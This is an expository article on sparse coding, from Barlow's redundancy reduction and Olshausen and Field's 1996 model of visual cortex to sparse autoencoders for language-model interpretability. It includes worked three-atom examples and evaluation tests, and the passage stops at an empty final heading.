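# Sparse coding from visual neuroscience to sparse autoencoders in interpretability

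## What a learned dictionary is and how it can be judged

Sparse coding represents each item in a dataset (a patch of a photograph, a snippet of sound, a vector of numbers from inside a neural network) as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a large set learned from the data. The set is called a dictionary, and each pattern is an atom. An item's weights, nearly all of them zero, are its sparse code. Neuroscientists have used sparse coding to explain cells in the visual cortex, and engineers have used it to repair damaged images. AI researchers use it, in the form of small networks called sparse autoencoders, to look for interpretable units inside language models. The formula is nearly the same in each field, but the criteria for success differ considerably.

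Write x for a data item made of m numbers, D for a table whose p columns are the atoms, and a for the code, a list of p weights. The model is x ≈ Da. The usual objective, which Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, set out at length, sums the following quantity over all the training items and makes the total as small as possible:

½‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁

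The first term is half the squared distance between the item and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of the code, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, multiplied by a number λ that sets how heavily those weights are penalized. Both terms are needed because the reconstruction term alone doesn't favor sparse codes over others that fit equally well, and the penalty alone is minimized by a code of all zeros.

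L0, the number of non-zero weights, is a more literal measure of sparsity. But finding the best code with at most k non-zero weights generally means searching through subsets of atoms, which is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it quickly for large dictionaries). L1 is used instead because it gives a convex problem when the dictionary is fixed, so a downhill search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The two measures usually rise and fall together, but Mairal and colleagues show a case where raising λ makes the code denser.

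Learning alternates between two steps. The inference step keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the best code for each item. The dictionary update keeps the codes fixed and adjusts the atoms to reduce the remaining error. Each step is a convex problem, but the joint problem is not, so the procedure is not guaranteed to find the best possible dictionary, and runs from different starting points can end at different ones. Doubling an atom's length and halving its weight leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty, so an unconstrained algorithm would keep lengthening the atoms indefinitely. The standard remedy is to cap each atom's length at 1.

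For photographs, Mairal and colleagues give typical sizes of 10 × 10 pixels per patch (m = 100), p = 256 atoms and more than 100,000 training patches. Such a dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more atoms than the data have dimensions. Having more atoms lets the algorithm learn specialised ones, but it also means that many different codes fit the same item exactly.

### Three atoms in two dimensions

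The ambiguity already appears in two dimensions with three unit-length atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The signal x = (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first atom plus 1.6 times the second, but it also equals 2 times the third. Any weighted average of these two combinations also reproduces x exactly.

| Weights on the three atoms | L0 | L1 | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.6, 0 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
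| 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 4 |

Reconstruction error can't distinguish between these rows, because it is zero in all of them. The L1 penalty is lowest in the last row, where only one atom has a nonzero weight. The right-hand column shows why the choice of penalty matters. A penalty on squared weights, which is common elsewhere in statistics, is lowest in the middle row, where the signal is spread over all three atoms. A squared penalty pushes hard on large weights but barely at all on small ones, so it tends to leave small weights above zero. The L1 penalty pushes with the same force λ until the weight reaches zero.

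That constant force also makes the weight on a correct atom too small, an effect called shrinkage. Set λ = 0.2 and let c be the weight on the third atom. The objective becomes ½(2 − c)² + 0.2c, which is smallest at c = 1.8, not 2, so the rebuilt signal is (1.08, 1.44) instead of (1.2, 1.6). Mairal and colleagues prove a rule that confirms this answer. At the optimum, the inner product between the unexplained remainder and each atom must equal λ in absolute value if the atom is in use, and must not exceed λ in absolute value if it is idle. Here the remainder is (0.12, 0.16), and its inner products with the two idle atoms are 0.12 and 0.16, while its inner product with the third atom is 0.2, as the rule requires.

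When the atoms are all at right angles to one another, shrinkage becomes soft thresholding. Each atom's coefficient is its overlap with the signal, reduced in size by λ, or zero if the size of the overlap is smaller than λ. The coefficients that remain all lose the same amount, so weak ones lose proportionally more than strong ones. In the three-atom dictionary, every coefficient in the code for (1.2, 1.6) is zero when λ is 2 or more.

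A second signal, (1.6, 1.2), illustrates the dictionary update. With λ still at 0.2, inference returns 0.575 of (1, 0) and 1.375 of (0.6, 0.8), and leaves (0.2, 0.1) unexplained. One common form of update adds a small multiple of that remainder to each atom in use, in proportion to the atom's weight, and then enforces the length cap. The diagonal atom therefore turns slightly towards the horizontal, which brings it closer to the signal's direction. Over many thousands of signals, these updates turn the atoms towards directions that let the data be rebuilt with small error and small weights.

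Sparse coding resolves the ambiguity by assuming that few causes are at work at a time, which may be wrong. Suppose the signal (1.2, 1.6) came from two separate causes, one along each axis, that happened to occur together. Then the sparse answer, 2 of the diagonal atom, is false, and we can't detect the mistake from the signal alone. Mathematicians have proved that the assumption leads to the correct answer under certain conditions, most of which require that the atoms overlap very little. Mairal and colleagues warn that learned dictionaries do not meet those conditions, and that one should be careful about treating a code as a stand-in for its signal.

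### Dense, sparse and local codes

*Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex* (Földiák, 2002) places sparse codes between two extremes, local codes and dense codes. A local code has one unit for each item, like a keyboard with one key per letter. In a dense code, about half the units are active for any given item, as in the binary numbers computers use to store letters, where no single bit stands for "q".

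Olshausen's *Things we think we know, and things we should know* gives rough capacities for local, dense and sparse codes. With N units that are either on or off, a local code can represent N things, a dense code 2ᴺ, and a sparse code with K active units on the order of Nᴷ. For 100 units, the local code can represent 100 things, a sparse code with five active units about 75 million, and the dense code about 10³⁰, far more than anyone could use. The dense code is harder to read, since a reader has to check every unit to learn anything. It can also represent only one item at a time, because two dense patterns become jumbled when superimposed, whereas a sparse code can represent several at once.

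Földiák cautions that a sparse code's units need not mean anything. If each item were assigned a small random set of units, the code could be just as sparse as one whose units stand for meaningful properties, and a reader could still check whether a given item was present. But the code would give no clue to what two items have in common, and no way to deal with a new one. *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) suggests why sparseness and meaning so often go together. A scene of millions of pixels has a fairly small number of causes, so looking for a few components is a reasonable way to look for those causes. The paper rightly calls this a heuristic.

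### Activations, and neurons with many meanings

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token. These numbers, called activations, replace the pixels as x in the formula. In some layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, so a layer of 512 neurons yields a vector of 512 numbers. Individual neurons are usually hard to interpret because they can respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model, for example, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

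The three atoms suggest how this can happen. If the two coordinates are two neurons and the three atoms are three properties of the text that the network represents, then the first neuron is active when either the first or the third property is present, though the two may be unrelated. With three properties and two neurons, some sharing is unavoidable. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) gives the usual hypothesis that one neuron can represent several properties with no loss of accuracy if they rarely occur together. Having few properties present at once also makes sparse coding a plausible tool for separating them again. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* describes a decomposition of a 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 units, including units for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

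A single layer can contain both neurons with one meaning and neurons with many, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. According to the paper, recent work tracing a model's internal computations left out the simple comparison with neurons, so nobody knows how much learned dictionaries improve on them.

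### Four tests

Optimisation always returns a dictionary, whether or not it is a good one, so the result has to be tested. Four tests cover most of the requirements researchers have set.

Reconstruction at a given sparsity measures how closely the codes rebuild the data when only a limited number of weights may be non-zero. The common score is explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the data from their mean. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. The score means little without L0, the number of non-zero weights, because a code that can use every atom can usually rebuild anything.

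A dictionary can be judged by whether it recovers the true sources, meaning that its atoms match the patterns that generated the data. This test requires data whose sources are known, which in practice means artificial data. One method is to measure the angle between each true source and its nearest atom. Another, which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses, is to pair atoms and sources one to one, so that a single atom cannot count as a match for two sources.

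A dictionary agrees with the system studied if the brain or the network itself works with anything like the dictionary's atoms. For the visual cortex, researchers test this by comparing the atoms with recordings from cells. For a language model, they alter one unit of the code and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Readable labels are weaker evidence of this agreement than they look. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish a label's ability to predict which inputs switch a unit on, which is a fact about the dictionary, from the claim that the model computes with that unit, which needs separate evidence.

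A dictionary is useful for a task, such as removing noise from a picture or detecting harmful text, if it helps to do that task better than the simplest alternative. For example, a detector built on sparse codes that is right 90% of the time fails this test if a plain linear classifier, trained on the raw activations with the same labels, is right 92% of the time.

A good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the others. In particular, good reconstruction is often wrongly taken as a sign that the atoms are the true ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this inference on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, built each data item from about 20 of them, and trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. When some directions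 were common and others rare, as tends to happen in real data, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost exclusively the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest weights for each item, found 43%. This is the ambiguity of the three atoms on a larger scale, because there are so many directions in 100 dimensions that a wrong set can explain most of the variance.

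Recovery can depend on the number of weights kept per item, and nobody knows the right number for real data. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 planted sources in which that same fixed-number design recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 weights per item but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

A dictionary can also recover the true sources perfectly and still reconstruct signals inaccurately. Even if the three-atom dictionary contains exactly the true sources, shrinkage at λ = 0.2 reduces a coefficient of 2 to 1.8, and a signal of length 0.2 along the diagonal to zero.

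The codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) produce the same picture, so an engineer who only wants a clean photograph can use either. More generally, Mairal and colleagues note that a good estimate of the true code guarantees good denoising, but the converse does not hold. Someone who wants to read the code as an account of what a network is doing therefore cannot treat the two codes as interchangeable.

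The gap between usefulness and agreement is harder to see, because a successful intervention is easily mistaken for an explanation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that Makelov and others published in 2024. Editing a network's activations along a certain direction changed its answer as one would expect if the network used that direction to represent a concept. The direction was the sum of two parts. One tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second, along a route the network had not been using. The direction was therefore useful for controlling the answer, even though it was not the network's own mechanism.

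## Sparse codes for natural images, 1961 to 1997

Sparse coding of images began as an explanation of cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Each visual cell responds to only part of the scene, and its receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that drives it. The receptive field of a simple cell in V1 consists of parallel strips, with those where light excites the cell lying beside those where light inhibits it. Vision scientists describe these cells as localised (they cover a small area), oriented (they prefer edges or bars at one angle) and bandpass (they respond to detail within a limited range of sizes). Spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across a given width, measures how fine the detail is. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) gives a simple cell's usual range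 as one to two octaves, where each octave is a doubling of frequency.

None of this explains why the cells have these properties. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, likened physiologists to people who know a wing's feathers and muscles in detail but don't know that birds fly. His main proposal was that relays along the sensory pathways recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused. For simplicity, he assumed that there is no noise and that an impulse is either present or absent. A relay can then reduce redundancy only by using fewer impulses on average, so it should use fewer impulses for common messages than for rare ones.

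His smallest example is a relay with two input nerve fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose that in 100 moments neither A nor B fires in 80, A fires alone in 12, both fire in 7, and B fires alone in 1. An economical code keeps both outputs silent in the most common case and fires both in the rarest. If X alone means "A without B" and Y alone means "A and B together", the outputs use 21 impulses where the inputs used 27. X fires exactly when A and B differ, which nobody could discover by studying its response to each input separately.

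Barlow predicted from such cases that a cell's output might correspond to a rather complex feature of the input. He also noted that the sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, so each cell could fire very rarely. For amusement, he speculated that a handful of active cells, perhaps only one, might represent everything an animal senses at a given moment. His later paper *Single Units and Sensation* included a more moderate version among five "dogmas": the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons.

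### Field's measurements of natural scenes

The efficiency of an image code depends on the images it represents. For *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) photographed six scenes in England and Greece, avoiding buildings and roads. In all six, the amplitude at spatial frequency f fell roughly as 1/f. Power, the square of amplitude, therefore fell as 1/f², which leaves about the same energy in every octave.

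Field then compared codes built from Gabor functions, which are commonly used to describe simple cells. A Gabor function is a wave whose amplitude falls off in all directions along a bell-shaped curve. Every code had about as many units as the image had pixels, but the codes differed in bandwidth, the range of frequencies to which each unit responds. For each bandwidth, Field measured how much of the total variance in the responses came from the few per cent of units that were most active.

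He tried two artificial images first. For scattered dots, the broadest bandwidths packed the most variance into the fewest units, because a unit that covers a tiny area must respond to a wide range of frequencies. For a sum of ten gratings (regular stripes), the narrowest bandwidths did best. For the natural scenes, with one possible exception, the best bandwidths lay between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, which agrees well with measurements of simple cells.

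Field acknowledged that this result supports Barlow only indirectly. Field's code keeps the number of units fixed and preserves the information, so it cannot reduce redundancy. It converts relations between pixels into a lopsided distribution of responses, in which most units are nearly silent and a few are strongly active. A later stage could then remove the redundancy by using only the strongly active units. Field warned that six images could not prove anything and that functions he had not tried might do better. He was also reluctant to call the units feature detectors, because he had not taken into account which features matter to an animal.

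In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994), Field extended the measurements to 55 calibrated scenes and proposed high kurtosis as the signature of a sparse code. Kurtosis compares a distribution's tails with those of the Gaussian bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 0 by the usual convention. It is high when most values are close to zero and a few are very large. In Field's measurements, kurtosis peaked when the code's bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. But Field had chosen the shape of the units in advance, so it was still unknown whether an algorithm given only photographs would arrive at the same shapes.

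### Why principal components fail

Several researchers had already tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds patterns at right angles to one another and orders them by how much of the data's variance each accounts for. PCA produces what Field called a compact code, in which the same few patterns carry most of the energy in every image, so the rest can be discarded. He contrasted this with a sparse distributed code, in which all units are equally likely to be active across the whole collection, but only a few are active for any one image.

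Olshausen and Field applied PCA to patches of 8 × 8 pixels and obtained 64 patterns that spread across the whole patch. Most did not resemble any known cortical receptive field. The first few seemed oriented, but only because they combined a small number of low frequencies. This is clear from a control in which noise with the same amplitudes as the photographs, but random phases, yields components that look identical to those from the photographs.

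Each wave in an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. A sharp edge occurs where waves of many frequencies line up, so randomising the phases destroys the edges without changing the amplitudes. PCA uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which depend on the amplitudes, so edges affect it only through their contribution to the amplitudes.

Olshausen and Field demonstrated the same limitation with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated a new picture that matched the original's statistics for all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, but the lines did not appear. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3 × 3 blocks, the local line structure returned. To learn oriented cells, an algorithm needs information about more than two pixels at a time.

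### The 1996 algorithm

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, a letter to *Nature* in June 1996, supplied that information through a penalty on the code. Their cost function is

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where the first sum runs over the pixels of a patch. I(x, y) is the brightness at a pixel, each φᵢ is an atom (a "basis function" in the paper), aᵢ is its weight, and σ is a scaling constant. As in the modern objective, the first part measures reconstruction error and the second penalises dense codes.

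Olshausen and Field tried three versions of the penalty S and got qualitatively similar results. Each version gives a higher penalty to activity divided equally between two atoms than to the same total energy on one atom. The table gives the penalty for each arrangement when the squared weights sum to 1 and σ is 1. The last column gives the Bayesian interpretation, in which choosing a penalty amounts to assuming a distribution for the weights before seeing the image.

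| S(x) | Weights 1 and 0 | Weights 0.71 and 0.71 | Assumed distribution of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | 1.00 | 1.41 | Exponential |
| log(1 + x²) | 0.69 | 0.81 | Cauchy |
| −e^(−x²) | −1.37 | −1.21 | A sparse shape with no standard name |

For each patch, inference lets the weights change until they settle, according to the equation

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(aᵢ/σ)

Here bᵢ is the overlap between atom i and the image, Cᵢⱼ is the overlap between atoms i and j, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. The first term drives a unit in proportion to how well its atom matches the image. The second reduces that drive by the part of the match that the active atoms already account for, and the third pushes the unit's weight towards zero.

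The earlier three-atom example shows this competition. With the signal (1.2, 1.6), the atoms begin with drives of 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Once the diagonal atom's weight has settled at 1.8, it reduces the first atom's drive by 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, leaving 0.12. This is below the penalty of 0.2, so the first atom's weight goes to zero. All the weights adjust together, whereas matching pursuit, a method from signal processing, adds atoms one at a time.

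The learning rule changes each atom by a small step,

Δφᵢ = η⟨aᵢ(I − Î)⟩

where Î is the reconstruction, η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets denote an average over many patches. This is the same kind of correction that turned the diagonal atom towards the horizontal in the three-atom example. Both equations have an implementation in a network with local connections, which made the model more plausible as a description of the cortex. Instead of capping the atoms' lengths, the authors continually adjusted them so that all the weights had equal variance.

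The training data came from ten 512 × 512 pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Low frequencies account for most of the variance in natural images and would otherwise have dominated the squared error. Olshausen and Field therefore whitened the images by multiplying the amplitude at each frequency f by f, which cancels the 1/f decline in amplitude and gives all frequencies a similar weight. They also suppressed the highest frequencies to avoid artefacts of the square pixel grid.

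The main run learned 192 atoms on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, starting from random values. For each patch, it found the weights by conjugate gradient, a standard numerical method, and stopped when the cost function changed by less than 1%. It updated the atoms after every 100 patches. The dictionary became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

A patch of that size has 256 pixels, so a dictionary of 192 atoms is not overcomplete relative to the number of pixels. The paper instead defines overcompleteness relative to the number of meaningful dimensions, which is below 256 because high frequencies are filtered out.

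### Edges from photographs

The vast majority of the learned atoms were small, oriented patterns of light and dark strips at various positions, angles and scales, though the low-frequency atoms covered more of the patch. An atom is the pattern that a unit adds to the reconstruction. It can differ from the pattern the unit responds to, because other units also affect that unit's weight. The paper therefore measured receptive fields as a physiologist might, by presenting a spot at every position and recording each unit's response. The receptive fields had nearly the same form as the atoms but were somewhat more restricted in space.

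| Measure | Learned dictionary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bandwidth | 1.1 octaves (standard deviation 0.5) | About 1.5 in simple cells |
| Mean ratio of length to width | 1.3 (standard deviation 0.5) | About 2 in simple cells |
| Entropy of the weights | 4.0 bits | 4.6 bits with random atoms |
| Kurtosis of the weights | 20 | 7.0 with random atoms |

The mean squared error of the reconstruction was 10% of the image variance, an explained variance of 0.9. Entropy measures how unpredictable a weight is, and low entropy here means that most weights are close to zero. Olshausen and Field called the agreement with simple cells reasonable, which is fair for bandwidth. But the atoms are noticeably less elongated than the cells' receptive fields, and two averages cannot show whether the atoms cover the full range of cell shapes.

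In the baseline, which kept the atoms at their initial random values and used the same λ, inference still produced weights with a kurtosis of 7.0. The penalty makes a code sparse whatever the dictionary contains, so sparsity alone is no evidence that learning has found any structure. The relevant result is the rise in kurtosis from 7.0 to 20 after learning.

Olshausen and Field also tested whether the algorithm could recover known sources. They made each test image by combining a few sources, which were single pixels in one set of images, gratings in another, and overlapping Gabor functions in a third. Starting from random values, the algorithm learned the correct sources in all three cases. The Gabor test matters most for the later history because it showed that the method did not depend on the sources being orthogonal, a property that real data might lack.

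The paper presents this success in pictures of the learned atoms. It gives no recovery score and does not study how the method fails as the number of sources grows. The result shows that the algorithm can find sparse causes when they exist in data of this kind. The paper separately conjectures that natural scenes have such causes.

They also remarked that the edge-like atoms were unsurprising, since photographs contain localised, oriented structure. The resemblance to V1 is therefore only limited evidence that the cortex uses sparse coding. If edges are prominent in the data, several learning principles may find them, and the cortex could have developed its receptive fields through any of those principles.

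### Overcomplete dictionaries and cells that are not quite linear

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) explored consequences of sparse coding beyond the shape of receptive fields. It focused on overcomplete dictionaries, in which the sparsity penalty keeps active only the atoms needed to represent a given image. A unit's response therefore cannot be a purely linear function of the image, even though the reconstruction is a weighted sum of atoms.

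In the three-atom dictionary with λ = 0.2, for example, the stimulus (1.2, 0) gives the horizontal atom a weight of 1.0 and leaves the others at zero. The stimulus (0, 1.6) gives the vertical atom a weight of 1.4. Showing both stimuli together gives the diagonal atom a weight of 1.8 and the other two zero, whereas linear units would keep the weights of 1.0 and 1.4. A physiologist recording from the horizontal unit would find that a vertical stimulus, which has no effect by itself, abolishes the unit's response to a horizontal one.

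Real simple cells are fairly linear, and Olshausen and Field suggested that competition among overlapping atoms might explain their weak nonlinearities. The model also predicts how units should interact when an animal views natural scenes. Physiologists could test these predictions with recordings, which is a more demanding test than comparing receptive fields because many models that learn edges would not make the same predictions.

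### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski (1996) reached similar filters from a different starting point. In *Edges are the 'Independent Components' of Natural Scenes*, they took up Barlow's question, "Why do we have edge detectors?" They applied independent component analysis (ICA), which treats each data item as a mixture of statistically independent sources. ICA looks for filters whose outputs are as independent as possible, so that knowing one output tells you as little as possible about the others. Their network did this by maximising the information that its outputs carry about its inputs.

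Some of the ICA filters resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, Gabor functions, and the patterns from the sparse coding network. Bell and Sejnowski compared the ICA filters with filters from PCA and another whitening method, both of which remove correlations between pairs of outputs without making the outputs independent. The ICA filters gave sparser responses to natural scenes, as measured by kurtosis.

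Independence and sparseness are still different goals. Suppose the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA gives no basis for choosing these axes over any others. Sparse coding selects them because each point then needs only one non-zero weight. But the two weights are not independent, since one must be zero whenever the other is active. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both weights have magnitude 0.71 for every point, and their signs are independent. A method that optimized only for independence would produce this dense code.

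For natural images, the two goals lead to similar filters because filters that give nearly independent outputs also give sparse ones. Olshausen and Field had conjectured this in their workshop paper, where they also classed Bell and Sejnowski's network among related models that impose sparseness. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one algorithm, but weaker evidence that two unrelated principles both produce filters like those in V1.

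The mathematical connection is close when the dictionary has exactly as many atoms as the data have dimensions and reconstruction is exact. Each item x then has only one possible code, a = D⁻¹x, and no search is necessary. If the weights are independent and S is the negative logarithm of their assumed distribution, the most probable dictionary is the one that minimises

Σᵢ S(aᵢ) + log |det D|

summed over the data. The first part is the sparseness penalty. The second, the logarithm of the volume that the atoms span, stops the atoms from growing in order to shrink the weights, a job that Olshausen and Field gave to their length adjustment. Sparse coding adds an allowance for reconstruction error and permits extra atoms, at the price of a search for every code. Standard ICA is cheaper, because a trained filter produces each output in one step, but it cannot use an overcomplete dictionary. Lewicki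 and Sejnowski, in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, combined the two approaches by treating an overcomplete dictionary as a probabilistic model of the data.

### What the 1996 papers claimed

Olshausen and Field claimed that preserving information and making the code sparse are together sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. Their experiment supports this claim for localisation, orientation and tuning to scale. They did not claim that sparseness was necessary, and they expected that related algorithms could produce similar results.

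The 1996 model left other properties of V1 unexplained. Some simple cells respond more to movement in one direction than in the opposite direction, which a model trained on still photographs could not reproduce. The model also did not account for complex cells, whose responses are highly non-linear. Olshausen and Field asked whether the statistical dependencies that remain in natural images after sparse coding might explain these cells. They also hoped to extend the approach to higher visual areas and predict receptive fields not yet observed, since the model had only reproduced known ones.

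## Testing sparse coding against recordings from the visual cortex

In 1996, Olshausen and Field compared their atoms with simple cells mainly through two averages. Over the next fifteen years or so, researchers compared sparse coding models with the full range of receptive field shapes, measured how sparse V1 activity is, and looked for signs that the cortex adjusts itself to make its activity sparser.

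### The shapes of receptive fields

Van Hateren and van der Schaaf's *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998) applied ICA, a close relative of sparse coding, to 4,212 calibrated photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns. A typical run used 120,000 patches of 18 × 18 pixels. The paper compared the resulting filters, the counterparts of receptive fields, with published measurements from macaques.

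A statistical test detected no difference between the filters and the cells in four properties: spatial-frequency bandwidth, orientation bandwidth, length, and the ratio of length to width. The test was lenient, because van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the variation between different sets of photographs as their margin of error, which made it wide. They also rescaled the filters' lengths to fit the cells', so for length the test compared only the shapes of the distributions.

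The fifth property, preferred spatial frequency, did not match at all. Nearly all the filters preferred detail close to the finest the pixel grid could represent, whereas simple cells work at many scales. Coarse patterns were somewhat more common among the atoms of the 1996 model, but still far rarer than in V1. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought training on moving images was the most likely remedy, because in a preliminary analysis ICA on video produced many coarse filters, associated with fast motion. They also noticed that photographs of a reedy waterside and photographs taken inside a wood gave rather different filters. This suggests that natural scenes have more components than a patch has dimensions, which supports using overcomplete dictionaries.

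Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, made a stricter comparison. He showed anaesthetised macaques a random sequence of gratings and correlated each cell's spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) with the gratings to reconstruct its receptive field. He discarded 37 of 107 measurements, mainly to exclude cases where the eyes might have moved, and fitted a Gabor function to each of the remaining 70. He then summarised each shape by two numbers,

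nₓ = σₓf and nᵧ = σᵧf

where f is the spatial frequency of the wave, σₓ is the width of the bell curve across the strips, and σᵧ is its width along them. A field with σₓ = 0.2 degrees and f = 2 cycles per degree has nₓ = 0.4, and so does a field twice as wide with half the frequency. The two numbers therefore ignore size and keep only shape. Round blobs lie near (0, 0), and fields with several long strips lie far from it.

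The macaque cells lay roughly along a single curve that began near the origin. Ringach plotted ICA filters and the receptive fields of a sparse coding network on the same axes. The ICA filters clustered around one point, which meant they had nearly the same shape. The sparse coding fields were more varied, but the vast majority had more strips than the real cells. Neither method produced many blob-like fields, which respond to a wide range of orientations and are common in monkeys. The sparse coding fields did resemble those of the sharply tuned cells in that they tended to be odd-symmetric, with a light strip beside a dark one.

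Van Hateren and his colleagues had supplied the ICA filters, so the less favourable result came from new recordings and a new way of comparing shapes, not from a worse model. One likely reason for the difference is that blob-like cells respond down to the lowest frequencies, so their bandwidth in octaves is undefined and a bandwidth histogram would leave them out.

Ringach did not conclude that sparse coding was wrong. The predicted shapes depend on the choice of photographs, their preprocessing and the algorithm, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly. Squared error might also be the wrong measure of a good reconstruction, or simple cells might not represent the whole image. He published his data as a benchmark for later models.

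### Two repairs to the model

Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, changed the penalty. They described the earlier models as having soft sparseness, which keeps activity low on average but lets many units be slightly active. Their alternative, hard sparseness, limits the number of active units. The cost of a code becomes

½‖x − x̂‖² + θ × (number of non-zero weights)

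where x̂ is the reconstruction and θ is the price of using a unit. This is the L0 measure in place of L1. In the three-atom example with θ = 0.2, the diagonal atom costs 0.2 whatever its weight, so the weight stays at the correct value of 2, where the L1 penalty reduced it to 1.8. The other two atoms together would cost 0.4.

Choosing the best set of active units is NP-hard, so Rehn and Sommer built a network that finds an approximate answer. Its units inhibit one another through the same connections as in the 1996 model, but a threshold determines whether each unit is active. As a control, they also took ordinary soft codes, deleted the small weights and readjusted the rest, to see whether this crude pruning would work as well. With three times as many units as input dimensions, their network accurately predicted the distribution of receptive field shapes in cats and monkeys, including the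 blobs that had been missing.

A larger network might produce the same variety of shapes without a hard penalty. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons*, mention an L1 network with four times as many units as pixels that appears by eye to do this, though nobody had compared it quantitatively with recordings. No simulation comes close to the size of V1. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate that about 100,000 cortical neurons analyse the signals from a 14 × 14 array of input fibres, which makes the cortex roughly 500 times overcomplete.

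Zylberberg and colleagues were more concerned with whether a brain could run such an algorithm. Let Xₖ be the brightness of pixel k, nᵢ the activity of unit i, and Qᵢₖ the strength of the connection between them. The 1996 learning rule changes the connection in proportion to

nᵢ(Xₖ − Σⱼ nⱼQⱼₖ)

The sum runs over every unit in the network, so each synapse would need to know the strengths of connections on distant cells. Their model, SAILnet, replaces this with

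nᵢ(Xₖ − nᵢQᵢₖ)

which depends only on the pixel, the unit's own activity and the present strength of the connection. The terms that the new rule leaves out belong to the other units. If few units fire for any one image, and their firing is uncorrelated, these terms matter little on average, and Zylberberg and colleagues prove that the local rule then approximates the old one. Sparseness would thus have a use that Barlow and Field had not considered, since it would let each synapse learn from local information.

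Two further rules keep SAILnet in this condition. Inhibition between two units grows when they fire together more often than expected from their target rates, and a unit's threshold rises when it fires more than its target of 0.05 spikes per image. The units communicate by spikes, as real neurons do. The main network had 1,536 units for patches of 16 × 16 pixels, or six units per pixel. Zylberberg and colleagues report that it represented each patch's 256 pixel values with about 75 spikes on average.

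SAILnet's receptive fields covered the whole range of macaque shapes, from blobs to elongated edge detectors. But this comparison, like Ringach's, relied on fitting Gabor functions, which worked for only 116 of the 250 macaque fields. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) therefore compared the fields directly. They shifted, rotated and rescaled each model field to find the closest match to each macaque field. As a benchmark, they also matched each macaque field against the other 249. The model fields were slightly worse matches than the other macaque fields, and the difference was statistically significant. Larger networks would probably do better, since these had only 250 units.

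By this point sparse coding could reproduce the shapes of receptive fields recorded in the visual cortex, but many other methods can too, at least roughly, so shape alone can't show which principle the cortex follows. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding, ICA and several models of synaptic change are all forms of nonlinear Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the input and a nonlinear function of the cell's response are large at the same time. A broad class of these rules produces oriented receptive fields when applied to natural images. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) questioned the benefit of orientation. They found that oriented ICA filters remove only a little more redundancy than filters that merely decorrelate the pixels.

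Daniel Graham, a psychologist who is writing a book on sparseness with Field, observes in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that early networks trained on labelled images tended to learn Gabor-like filters, which respond to edges, in their first layer. He takes this as a sign that efficient learning from natural data leads to sparse codes even when networks aren't trained to produce them.

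### Measuring whether activity is sparse

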